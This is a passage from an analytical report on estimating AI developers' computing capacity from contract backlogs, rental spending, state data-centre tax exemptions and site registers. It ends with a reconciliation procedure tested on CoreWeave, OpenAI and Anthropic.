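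SpaceX's accounts might nevertheless include very little of this contract in RPO. Under the May terms, either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the enforceable amount was about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX could omit even that amount because the contract would count as lasting less than a year.

Matching filings from a buyer and a seller confirm that a contract exists and roughly how large it is, but not that the seller has installed any chips, since both companies take their figures from the contract.

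### From rental spending to chips

What a customer has already paid is better evidence of capacity in use than what it has promised to pay. Epoch AI converts rental spending to chips with this formula:

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The formula's denominator is the cost of renting one H100e for a year, or 8,760 hours. Epoch AI applies the formula to Anthropic at the end of 2024. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was growing quickly, so its rate at the end of 2024 was well above that year's average. Steady exponential growth between the two totals would imply a rate of about $4 billion a year then. Epoch AI assumes that growth was probably faster later in 2025, which lowers its central estimate to $3.58 billion.

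Epoch AI uses a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour by late 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. At $1.95 an hour, renting one H100e for a year costs $17,082, so $3.58 billion would rent about 209,000 H100e. Using the full-year total of $2.5 billion instead would give about 146,000.

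The formula assumes the customer pays for every hour, which is reasonable for reserved chips because they cost the same whether busy or idle. But a customer that pays only for the hours it uses can spread the same money over more chips. The table shows how Epoch AI's case changes with the price and the share of hours paid for.

| Price per H100e-hour | 100% of hours | 80% of hours | 60% of hours |
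|---|---|---|---|
| $1.51 | 271,000 | 338,000 | 451,000 |
| $1.95 | 210,000 | 262,000 | 349,000 |
| $2.52 | 162,000 | 203,000 | 270,000 |

The prices are the low end, middle and high end of Epoch AI's 90% range. Across that range, the estimate varies by a factor of 1.7, and it rises by two thirds if only 60% of hours are paid for. When Epoch AI also accounts for uncertainty in the spending, its 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000 H100e.

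Comparing two companies' spending can also mislead readers about their relative computing capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of the year, about three quarters as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

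A 2024 price is unreliable for contracts signed in 2026. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) cites short seller Jim Chanos's calculation that CoreWeave earns $9.2 million a year per megawatt of active power. If active power means IT power, CoreWeave would earn about $1.53 per H100-hour, or $0.87 per H100e-hour from a site full of GB200s.

New rentals have become more expensive at the same time. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, a combined 37.5%, so the same money would rent 27% fewer chips at the new prices. Gulf News (2026) reports that rental prices for older Nvidia chips, including the H100's generation, rose by 30% to 50% in a quarter. CoreWeave's average revenue per megawatt has not risen as much as its prices, presumably because many customers signed at earlier prices.

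Anthropic's latest results combine old and new prices. Its compute and infrastructure bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 77% more than in the second. That is $39.4 billion a year, for which the formula gives 2.3 million H100e at $1.95 an hour and 5.2 million at $0.87. Both estimates also assume that the whole bill was for chip rental, which is unlikely.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to expensive capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. If this capacity cost twice as much per chip as Anthropic's long-term contracts, the $5 billion bought only as much computing as $2.5 billion would have under those contracts. An analyst who applied the long-term price to the whole compute bill would then overestimate Anthropic's compute by about 34%.

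### Contracts that mislead

Akamai, best known for delivering websites quickly, signed a seven-year, $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic that may involve few AI chips or none. Akamai's chief executive, Tom Leighton, told analysts that the contract supports Anthropic's CPU workloads, according to Benzinga's *Akamai Technologies Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Well over 90% of the servers Akamai is deploying use CPUs. Converting the contract's value of about $1.66 billion a year at Epoch AI's 2024 price would give 97,000 H100e, which could therefore be far too high.

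Converting Akamai's contract to power using CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt also gives the wrong answer, 180 MW. Akamai expects its large deals to bring in about $22 million per megawatt, so the contract would need about 75 MW if that is a yearly figure. A reviewer who saw only "$11.6 billion, cloud services" in a list of commitments would have no reason to treat the contract differently from one for GPUs.

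Resold capacity can also be counted twice. Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other companies. Suppose it rents a cluster from a neocloud for $10 billion and resells the capacity to Anthropic for $12 billion. The neocloud would report $10 billion of backlog and Microsoft $12 billion of RPO. Adding them gives $22 billion for a single cluster, and converting that sum to chips would nearly double the estimated number. Subtracting Microsoft's rental contract would correct the error, but Microsoft does not disclose which rentals support which sales. It is safer to count either what the end users pay or what the owners hold, but not both.

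Cloud companies also sell access to AI developers' models. Epoch AI estimates from reported revenue-sharing payments that these sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic and the cloud company could each report that capacity as their own use.

Backlog is also concentrated in a few customers. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's RPO at the end of 2025. Connor and colleagues warn that several listed companies now depend on the growth of a few private ones, most notably OpenAI, whose finances investors cannot see. If OpenAI ordered more than it could pay for, several sellers' backlogs would be too high at once, and averaging across sellers would not correct the error.

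Some sellers also finance their customers. Amazon holds $8.0 billion of convertible notes in Anthropic and has offered it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Connor and colleagues compare such arrangements with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when carriers sold network capacity to each other. One of those carriers, Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002, and the SEC later alleged that its filings had not adequately disclosed how much its results depended on reciprocal deals. Seller-financed deals can still represent real chips, but they are weaker evidence that customers will keep paying for more.

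Contracts for chips that have not been made yet are the hardest to convert into H100 equivalents (H100e), because the conversion requires a price per H100e-hour and nobody knows what that price will be in 2030. Spending $10 billion a year would rent 585,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour, or 1.3 million at $0.87. Anthropic expects to pay $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. AMD has agreed to supply more than $20 billion of hardware if Anthropic takes all the initial capacity. National Law Review reports that Anthropic left $150–175 billion of such arrangements out of its total because they have no fixed dollar amount.

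The official total of $900.9 billion has the same problem. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of it is due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost half is due between 2031 and 2045. Since AI chips last only a few years, most of the hardware for that period has yet to be made.

### How firm the contracts are

Sean argues that the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the cloud companies' most dependable revenue. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. A September Reuters report, cited by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), found that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

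The contracts in the table support a similar share. They total $643.8 billion, of which Anthropic could cancel most of the SpaceXAI amount and $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract. Even if it paid SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month until the end of June 2027, only about $28 billion of that contract would be firm. On that basis, about $128 billion, or 20% of the total, is easy to cancel, and the remaining 80% is fairly firm if the sellers deliver.

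Anthropic can also afford its near-term payments. Sean counts about $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, twice what it owes in the following year. CoreWeave's customers expect to pay about $9 billion in advance within three months, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a signed contract. CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, so a seller that lost a customer today could probably find another.

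The totals may be unreliable for later years. Anthropic's $146.7 billion covers only 16% of its commitments, and most of its customers can leave at short notice, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. Mint reports that Corey Quinn, an economist at the cloud-cost company Duckbill, told CNBC that renegotiation of the ten-year Amazon contract was "almost a certainty". Most cloud contracts last five years or less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That should reduce the risk of default, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts.

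Connor and colleagues add that RPO depends on management's judgement about whether customers can and will pay, and that US rules set no numerical threshold for that judgement. Two groups of investors sued Oracle in early 2026 over its disclosures about AI infrastructure. One complaint cites Oracle's growing reliance on revenue from OpenAI. These are allegations, but they show that some investors do not treat every dollar of RPO as equally certain.

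Sellers may also fail to deliver. In October, some of Microsoft's rented capacity was already arriving behind schedule, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft does not provide. CoreWeave's backlog is subject to a similar condition. For the next year or so, late delivery is probably a bigger risk to a compute estimate than customer default.

Even a non-cancellable contract may fix the payment but not the amount of computing. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, or $11 billion a year if it spends evenly. That annual sum would rent about 820,000 H100e at $1.53 per H100e-hour, or about 1.4 million at $0.87.

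## State tax incentives for data centres

A cloud contract shows how much a customer has agreed to pay, but rarely where the machines will be. State tax records can often supply the location. Most US states charge sales tax on servers, and most exempt data centres from it. A state usually has to approve a particular site and the companies behind it before granting the exemption. Many states also estimate how much tax they have given up, which reviewers can use as a rough measure of equipment spending.

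### Types of incentive and the records they leave

A sales-tax exemption lets a data centre buy servers, cooling systems and other equipment without paying state, and often local, sales tax. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank CBPP, identifies it as the most common type of incentive. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) describes approval as virtually automatic, because most states set their thresholds when data centres were far smaller. The exemption usually covers replacement servers too, so a site can keep adding to the record for decades.

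A property-tax abatement reduces the yearly tax on land, buildings or equipment. Local governments usually grant it, often by a public vote. In St Joseph County, Indiana, officials voted 7–2 for Amazon's $11 billion campus near New Carlisle. Data Center Dynamics reports that the county halved Amazon's property tax for ten years and waived about 85% of the tax on the building shells for 35 years.

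A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a set amount. Illinois, for example, offers a credit worth 20% of construction workers' wages, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). Such credits depend on payroll, so they are a poor guide to how much hardware a company installs.

A negotiated award is a contract with one company and can combine several incentives. For the New Carlisle campus, the Indiana Economic Development Corporation (2024) promised Amazon 50 years of sales-tax exemptions and up to $18.3 million in credits that depend on the number of jobs.

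| Incentive | Usual record | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax exemption | Application and certificate, sometimes a public register, often a yearly estimate of lost tax | Site, companies involved, rough equipment spending |
| Property-tax abatement | Local agreement and vote, sometimes a note in the local accounts | Location, owner's legal name, planned investment |
| Tax credit | Application and award | Jobs or wages |
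| Negotiated award | Contract or official announcement | Company, investment targets, length of the deal |

Lost tax revenue may also appear in a government's own accounts. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) writes accounting rules for US states and localities. Its 2015 Statement No. 77 (GASB 77) requires governments that follow the board's rules to disclose how much revenue they lost to tax abatements each year. It defines an abatement as an agreement in which a government gives up tax revenue and a company promises something in return, such as investment or jobs.

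Readers can use a GASB 77 note to confirm a government's total tax abatements, but seldom the abatement for a particular site. Governments do not have to name the companies, count the deals or disclose the tax they will lose in future years, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that data-centre exemptions count as abatements under the rule because companies promise to invest or hire, but a state might reply that it grants the exemption to any company that meets the thresholds, without an agreement. Good Jobs First says local compliance is uneven and estimates that 50,000 to 60,000 of the country's 90,000 localities should be reporting.

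### Good Jobs First's surveys

Good Jobs First, the non-profit group that LeRoy directs, has produced the main national surveys of these incentives. It wants states to abolish the incentives, but its cost figures come largely from the states' own documents. These include audited accounts, programme reports and tax expenditure reports, which list the revenue a state gives up through each exemption.

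In April 2025 the group found that 32 states had incentives and that 12 of them did not publish even a total cost. Its November 2025 survey found sales-tax exemptions for data centres in at least 36 states, only 11 of which named the recipients, according to Stateline's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds*. The survey did not cover property-tax abatements, income-tax credits or cheap electricity.

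In April 2026 the group reported that 14 states published no figures for lost revenue. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists them, including North Carolina, South Carolina and Louisiana, where Meta is building Hyperion. Of the 11 states that named recipients, only Indiana was also among the 14. Virginia reports its losses, but Good Jobs First's senior analyst, Kasia Tarczynska, said the public could not learn which companies benefited or by how much, according to WYDaily (2025).

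Good Jobs First published new cost figures later in 2026 in a report called *Even Cloudier with a Greater Loss of Spending Control*. AutoInformed summarises its findings:

- Georgia expects to lose $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026 and nearly $3 billion in 2027.
- Texas expects its loss to rise from $1 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.3 billion in 2026.
- Virginia estimates that the state and its localities lost nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025.

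Indiana had also begun to disclose its losses by then. It reported $655 million as of 2025.

### From lost tax to equipment spending

The conversion takes one division:

exempt purchases = lost tax ÷ tax rate

If a state with a 5% sales tax loses $50 million in revenue to its data centre exemption, companies bought $1 billion of exempt goods. The rate used in this calculation has to cover the same taxes as the revenue loss. If the loss includes local sales taxes, for example, the rate must include them too. A mismatch is easy to miss in Georgia.

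In 2025 Georgia expected to lose $327 million to sales-tax breaks for data centres in the fiscal year to June 2026. Eight months later it raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The state's own sales-tax rate is 4%, as the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410* (2026) confirms by equating $625.1 million of lost state tax with $15.63 billion of purchases. At that rate, $2.5 billion of lost tax would correspond to $62.5 billion of purchases.

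That answer is much too high because the $2.5 billion includes about $1.1 billion of local tax. The average local rate is 3.49%, according to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408* (2026), so the combined rate is 7.49% and the exempt purchases are about $33.4 billion. As a check, the local tax alone implies $31.5 billion of purchases and the remaining $1.4 billion of state tax implies $35 billion, which is close enough given how heavily the published figures are rounded.

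The $33.4 billion total probably overstates what data centres bought, because it covers both an exemption for data centres alone and a broader one for companies in certain industries, including data centres, that buy more than $15 million of computers. A University of Georgia study by Justice and Shepherd (2025) examined only the data-centre exemption. It projected lost state tax of $474.2 million in 2025 and $625.1 million in 2026, and the state's fiscal notes use these projections. Averaging the two years to match the fiscal year gives purchases of about $13.7 billion. If both state estimates are sound, data centres bought between $13.7 billion and $33.4 billion of exempt goods.

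Georgia's analysts attribute 37% of the purchases in 2026 to maintenance and replacement at existing sites, so not all of the spending adds computing capacity. The rest includes ordinary servers and cooling equipment as well as AI chips, and the state does not publish a breakdown.

The same division gives totals for three other states. The rate for Ohio comes from Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026), and the loss from CBS News.

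| State | Lost tax | Rate | Exempt purchases | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion | 7.49% | $33 billion | Includes computers for other industries |
| Texas, fiscal 2026 | $1.3 billion | 6.25% | $21 billion | Includes electricity |
| Virginia, fiscal 2025 | Nearly $2 billion | 6% | Up to $33 billion | Uses the rate in Loudoun County, the main cluster |
| Ohio, 2025 | $1.57 billion | 5.75% | $27 billion | Assumes the loss excludes local tax |

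The four totals come to about $114 billion, roughly a quarter of the hyperscalers' 2025 capex, although the periods differ and many of the buyers are not hyperscalers.

Electricity distorts the Texas figure only slightly when a site is buying new equipment. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a data centre drawing a constant 100 MW would spend about $44 million a year on power and save $2.7 million in tax. Filling 100 MW of IT power with GB200s at the prices used for Meta would cost $1.4–2.4 billion and save $90–149 million. But the electricity saving recurs every year, so it could account for most of the tax loss at an older site with little new equipment.

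A larger problem is that many published losses are forecasts. In 2023 Texas expected to lose $130 million in fiscal 2025, and in 2025 it raised that figure to $1 billion. LeRoy and Tarczynska found that Virginia raised its estimate for fiscal 2022 from $81 million to $411 million after changing its method. An analyst who calculated equipment spending by dividing each estimate by the tax rate would have wrongly concluded that spending had multiplied.

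Some forecasts of lost tax revenue are also calculated from assumed spending. According to Mirror Indy, Indiana's analysts expected companies to buy $2.2–13.2 billion of equipment and applied the 7% tax rate to get a loss of $150–900 million, so dividing that loss by 7% would only return their assumption. Journalists at Sherwood News used the same method to get the $3.3 billion tax break reported for Hyperion, multiplying about $35 billion of expected GPU spending by Louisiana's combined rate of 9.56% (Angelo, 2026, *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*). Only losses that a state calculates from companies' actual claims are independent evidence of spending. Ohio's tax department described its figures from 2024 onwards as "calculated actuals".

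### Awards at known sites

Indiana's disclosure comes unusually close to linking an amount, a company and a site. More than 83% of the benefit in 2025 went to Amazon. If that share held in earlier years, Amazon saved about $544 million of the $655 million, which implies $7.8 billion of purchases at a 7% tax rate. That is about $11,000, including servers, networks and cooling, for each of the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI estimates were at Amazon's Indiana campus at the end of 2025. The figure is plausible for a chip that Amazon designs itself. However, Amazon may have bought some of the equipment for other Indiana sites, and the tax figure may not run to the end of 2025.

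Ohio has committed $2.3 billion of exemptions, including $600 million each to affiliates of Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Signal Ohio. At the state sales tax rate of 5.75%, $600 million corresponds to $10.4 billion of equipment. The awards list companies but not sites. According to a news report on the Ohio House of Representatives website, the contracts exempt these companies' equipment anywhere in the state. The commitments are also a poor guide to the total revenue lost, because Ohio lost more than two thirds of that $2.3 billion in 2025 alone.

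Texas publishes the opposite kind of record. The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* lists each site with its owner, occupant, operator and start date, but without dollars, megawatts or addresses. Two of the five Anthropic sites whose debt Epoch AI studied are in Texas, and the register includes both:

| Site | Owner | Occupant | Operator | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber Lake | Cipher Barber Lake LLC | Anthropic | Fluidstack USA II Inc. | 7 November 2025 |
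| Abernathy | FS AB LLC | Anthropic | FS AB LLC | 20 January 2026 |

The register thus confirms both locations and adds a third, Nexus Data Centers, where it lists Anthropic as the occupant. *Texas Data Centers*, a database by the small investigative outlet Subtxt Press, places that site near Hubbard in Hill County. If Anthropic declared its sites to a regulator, the regulator could check that the list included all three.

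Subtxt Press also notes that company filings describe Fluidstack, rather than Anthropic, as Barber Lake's main tenant. The two records agree, because Anthropic leases its capacity from Fluidstack. Subtxt Press gives the lease as 300 MW, while Epoch AI gives 207 MW of IT power. The 300 MW may be facility power, since the ratio of 1.45 is within the normal range for facility power to IT power.

The "occupant" column does not always show who uses the chips. For Barber Lake, it lists the user, Anthropic. For the Abilene campus that serves OpenAI, it lists Oracle in eight of the ten entries and never lists OpenAI. A reviewer who added up sites by occupant would credit Anthropic with capacity it rents, but would credit Oracle with capacity that serves OpenAI.

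Some entries suggest where the chips behind a loan are, information that lenders' documents usually omit. For example, one operator of the Switch AUS 4 data centre is Coreweave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC. DDTL usually stands for delayed draw term loan, so some of the chips behind one of CoreWeave's loans are probably at that site.

Other entries record a change of use. Cipher, a bitcoin-mining company, registered its Black Pearl site in 2024 with itself as occupant. That entry ended on 22 January 2026, and a new one began the next day with Amazon as occupant.

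The register also sets a minimum size for its list of large projects. A company must promise to invest $500 million and pay to reserve 20 MW of transmission capacity, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At Epoch AI's ratios of facility to IT power, 20 MW could run 8,100 to 12,500 H100s. But a listed company may not have reached the minimum yet, since companies have five years to meet the investment and job targets. By July 2026 the state had audited 20 of its 138 registered data centres and found six in breach, including one that had lost its power agreement.

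Not all the sites house AI chips. Subtxt Press counted 22 cryptocurrency mines among 112 facilities in early 2026. The register also covers only part of the industry. The Texas Tribune found 335 data centres in operation and 248 more in planning. Small sites do not qualify, and companies can choose not to apply, although a company that kept a 100 MW GB200 cluster off the register would owe the $90–149 million of sales tax calculated above.

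### Code names, shell companies and non-disclosure agreements

Technology companies often apply for tax incentives through a shell company, a legal entity with little business of its own. They may give the project a code name and ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*, these arrangements protect companies' reputations and avoid alerting competitors.

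Meta's name does not appear in the Texas register. Subtxt Press links Meta to two entries, Winner LLC in Fort Worth and Wurldwide LLC in El Paso, and Hunterbrook Media also treats Wurldwide as a confirmed Meta company. In Louisiana, the Hyperion tax break went to Laidley LLC, a Delaware company that Meta owns. Google's usual shell in Texas, Design, LLC, is easier to recognise because it often appears in the same entry as Google.

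Hunterbrook Media traced Project Klondike, a 600-acre plan in Piqua, Ohio, to Meta. The city had approved a tax abatement while an NDA prevented officials from naming the owner. The developer, J5 LLC, gave the address of a building at Meta's headquarters in its annual Nevada filing and listed a former Facebook deputy general counsel as manager. This is strong evidence that Meta is behind the project, though Meta did not comment.

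Sharing an officer with a known Meta company is weaker evidence that a company belongs to Meta. Hunterbrook Media looked at 78 companies that listed the same manager as an officer, but she works for a corporate-services firm that sets up companies for clients. Six of the 78 had links to data centres, and four of those were already known to be Meta's. The other two were J5 and Hatchbo LLC. Hatchbo has agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment, but there is no confirmation that it belongs to Meta.

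Building records can fill in what the tax register leaves out. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives the address of a $350 million, 280,000-square-foot data centre called THM1A in Haskell, Texas. It names the owner as Homebound Group LLC and lists no tenant. More than a year later, the tax register listed Homebound's Thelma Data Center with Google as occupant. These are very likely the same project, since the owner matches and the names THM and Thelma are similar.

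A second match is less certain. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) lists a data centre in Gray County called Project Pumpkin 1A, owned by IP Meitner Land LLC. The tax register lists a Meitner Data Center with a similarly named owner, IP Meitner DTC, LLC, and Google as occupant. The Pumpkin building is 2.7 times as large as the one in Haskell but costs only 14% more, so neither floor space nor building cost is a reliable guide to computing capacity.

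The names in a register can also change. Subtxt Press found four data centres near Dallas whose listed occupant was Green Chile Ventures LLC, and saw nothing linking the company to any known hyperscaler. By December 2026 the register listed Oracle as the occupant of all four. Either Green Chile was Oracle's shell or Oracle took over the tenancy. Reviewers should keep dated copies, since the current register shows only the latest name.

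A shell company can help a reviewer when its parent uses it at several sites. The Texas register lists Paile LLC as the occupant of five sites with several different owners, so identifying Paile's parent would identify the user of all five.

### Taxpayer confidentiality

Officials usually justify secrecy by citing taxpayer confidentiality laws. Ohio's tax department said it could not release figures for revenue lost before 2024 because fewer than ten companies had claimed the exemption. Indiana's analysts gave a similar reason in 2024. If only two companies claim an exemption, each can subtract its own savings from the total and work out roughly what the other spent. Confidentiality rules therefore tend to hide totals when they would reveal the most about a single company.

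Critics reply that an exemption is public spending, so voters should know who receives it and what the companies provide in return. LeRoy and Tarczynska want states to publish each site's tax savings and the ultimate owner behind any shell company. Eleven states already name recipients, which weakens the case for keeping names secret. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold amounts than names, but states can sometimes release amounts too, as Indiana did with Amazon's share.

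### Repeals, pauses and caps

Repealing a sales tax exemption for data centres can save a state money, but it can also remove a record of where companies are building. Companies stop applying for the exemption, and the state stops estimating its cost. Data centres then pay sales tax like other businesses, and the state's total revenue figure does not show their payments separately.

In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data centre tax incentives considered bills to reduce or end them, according to a Bloomberg Tax study summarised in Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). CBPP, which counts 40 states with some kind of subsidy, found that such bills passed in only eight, and that only Maine repealed its incentives completely. Georgia kept its exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income,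 Property Tax Push*.

The Texas register could be next, because the chair of the state's Senate Committee on Finance has promised a bill to reform or repeal the exemption. The committee's *Minutes* (2026) show the exemption's estimated cost rising from $14.6 million for 2014–15 to a projected $3.3 billion for 2028–29.

Pauses in new exemptions distort the record more gradually. Ohio has stopped accepting new applicants, and the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity reports that the governor paused the state's programme from July 2026. Companies that already have exemptions may keep claiming them, so the published tax loss could level off even while new sites open without exemptions. An analyst could mistake this for a slowdown in construction.

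In 2026, New York considered limiting the size of each award, which would affect the tax-loss calculation. With a 5% tax and a cap of $50 million per project, the lost tax would stop growing after the first $1 billion of equipment, even if the owner installed more chips.

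## Checking a declared figure against all the records together

Tax losses and capex can both change for reasons unrelated to computing capacity, and a reviewer who relies on one record is unlikely to notice. Accountants handle a similar problem through reconciliation, in which they compare a company's cash book with its bank statement and list the payments that explain the difference. A reviewer can check a declaration of compute against other records in much the same way.

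### The procedure

The reviewer starts from the declared figure and takes five steps:

1. Define the figure. Note the unit, the date, whether power means IT power or facility power, and whether the company owns the chips or uses them.
2. Estimate the same quantity from other records, preferably ones that the declaring company did not write or that an auditor checked.
3. Give each estimate a range, and list the errors that the range includes.
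4. Remove double counting by comparing owners with owners and users with users.
5. Explain the difference that remains. Work out how much each possible cause could account for, and ask the company about the rest.

A declared figure and a record from different dates can differ even when both are correct. CoreWeave's power capacity rose from 590 to 850 MW in the last quarter of 2025, so a reviewer who compared a December declaration with a September record would find a 44% gap. It also helps to trace each input to its origin, because two estimates that share an input will tend to agree even when that input is wrong.

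### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best public test of the procedure because it has published chip counts, power and revenue.

| End of year | Power | GPUs | Source of the GPU count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW | 17,000 | CoreWeave's registration statement |
| 2023 | 70 MW | 53,000 | CoreWeave's registration statement |
| 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 | CoreWeave's registration statement |
| 2025 | 850 MW | About 497,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |

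CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 W per GPU. Epoch AI assumes the 290 MW is IT power, which puts the figure about 1% above its own estimate for an H100. This agreement supports the count and indicates that the chips are H100s, since the mix of older cards in the 2022 fleet averaged 588 W per GPU, and chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200, draw more than 2,000 W. A company could still hide H100s from this test by understating its chip count and its power in the same proportion.

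For 2025, CoreWeave published its power every quarter but no chip counts. Epoch AI assumes the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a delay for installation. Epoch AI then divides each quarter's new megawatts among the chip models, at 1,472 W per H100, 2,080 W per Blackwell B200 and 2,258 W per Blackwell B300. This adds about 247,000 GPUs. The whole fleet comes to about 781,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000.

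Revenue is a more independent check, because customers pay it and an auditor examines the yearly total. Epoch AI assumes that H100s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwell chips for $3, that customers pay for 80% of hours, and that CoreWeave installed its new chips evenly within each quarter. On these assumptions, CoreWeave's fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, with a range of $4.65–5.23 billion. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

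The agreement is better evidence for the old chips than for the new ones. The roughly 250,000 GPUs from before 2025 account for about $3.5 billion of the implied revenue, while chips that arrived during the fourth quarter earned revenue for an average of about six weeks. Removing 20,000 H100s that ran all year would lower the implied revenue by $0.28 billion, enough to reach the bottom of the range. A reviewer would have to remove more than 100,000 Blackwell chips installed in the fourth quarter to get the same effect, and CoreWeave added only about 120,000 GPUs in that quarter.

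The next quarter's revenue is a much better test of those chips. On the same assumptions, the fleet at the end of 2025 would earn about $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.4 billion without the fourth-quarter additions. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's revenue for that quarter at $2 billion. Chips installed during the quarter should have brought in perhaps $0.2 billion more, so the match is not exact, but revenue of $2 billion is hard to explain without most of the fourth-quarter additions.

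The implied revenue also depends on the price assumptions. If customers paid for 90% of hours instead of 80%, it would rise to about $5.5 billion for 2025, more than CoreWeave reported. A reviewer who chose the assumptions after seeing the reported revenue could make almost any fleet match it.

Epoch AI also compares CoreWeave with the Abilene campus that serves OpenAI. It estimates that Abilene had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have 734,000 H100e, which is 6% below the main estimate and outside its 90% range.

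This check is weaker than it looks because a site may have power before all its chips arrive. That may have happened at Abilene, which uses Blackwells, since 590 MW of GB200s would provide about 714,000 H100e at the wattage used earlier. If some of CoreWeave's 850 MW also had no chips yet, its fleet would be smaller than estimated. Epoch AI's range covers errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the installation delay and the power per Blackwell chip, but it does not allow for missing chips or for differences between CoreWeave's purchases and the market's. An error of about 6% either way is probably more realistic than 3%.

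An uncertainty range does not account for mixed-up units. Epoch AI writes that CoreWeave held another 79,000 GPUs that were not yet running at the end of 2025, but Epoch's totals with and without these chips are 520,000 and 497,000 GPUs, a difference of only 23,000. The 79,000 is probably in H100 equivalents (H100e), since 23,000 to 30,000 Blackwell chips would provide roughly that much compute.

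### OpenAI

A reviewer has to estimate OpenAI's chip count from its declared 1.9 GW. Because OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that the capacity added each year uses the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Reported cloud spending gives a second estimate of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, its annual rate was about $24 billion by the end of 2025, roughly 50% above that year's total. At rental prices from that period, the spending-to-chips formula gives 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

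The two central estimates are only 6% apart, but the spending range is wide. At the same ratio of chips to power, the spending record would have been consistent with any declaration between about 1.2 and 2.6 GW, so it could have ruled out a claim of 4 GW but not one of 2.4 GW. The estimates were further apart at the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000, though their ranges overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because turning a year's spending into a rate on 31 December takes more assumptions.

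The comparison supports reading the 1.9 GW as IT power, because facility power would imply just over 1 million H100e, below the entire range estimated from spending. But Friar's figures are OpenAI's own, and the spending figures are press reports that could also come from OpenAI, so the check may be less independent than it appears.

The 1.9 GW probably excludes the capacity on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, which could add as much as about 435,000 H100e. A regulator could simply sum Microsoft's and OpenAI's figures if only Microsoft declared that capacity as its own use, but would have to subtract it once if both companies declared it.

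### Anthropic's spending and power in 2025

The two records disagree much more for Anthropic, whose reported spending was 42% of OpenAI's but whose estimated power was about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI has suggested causes for this gap, and Anthropic's prospectus now makes it possible to estimate roughly how much of the gap those causes explain.

An error in the reported spending explained a small part of the gap. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, which raises the ratio to 45%. That category may include more than cloud rental, so the true correction could be smaller.

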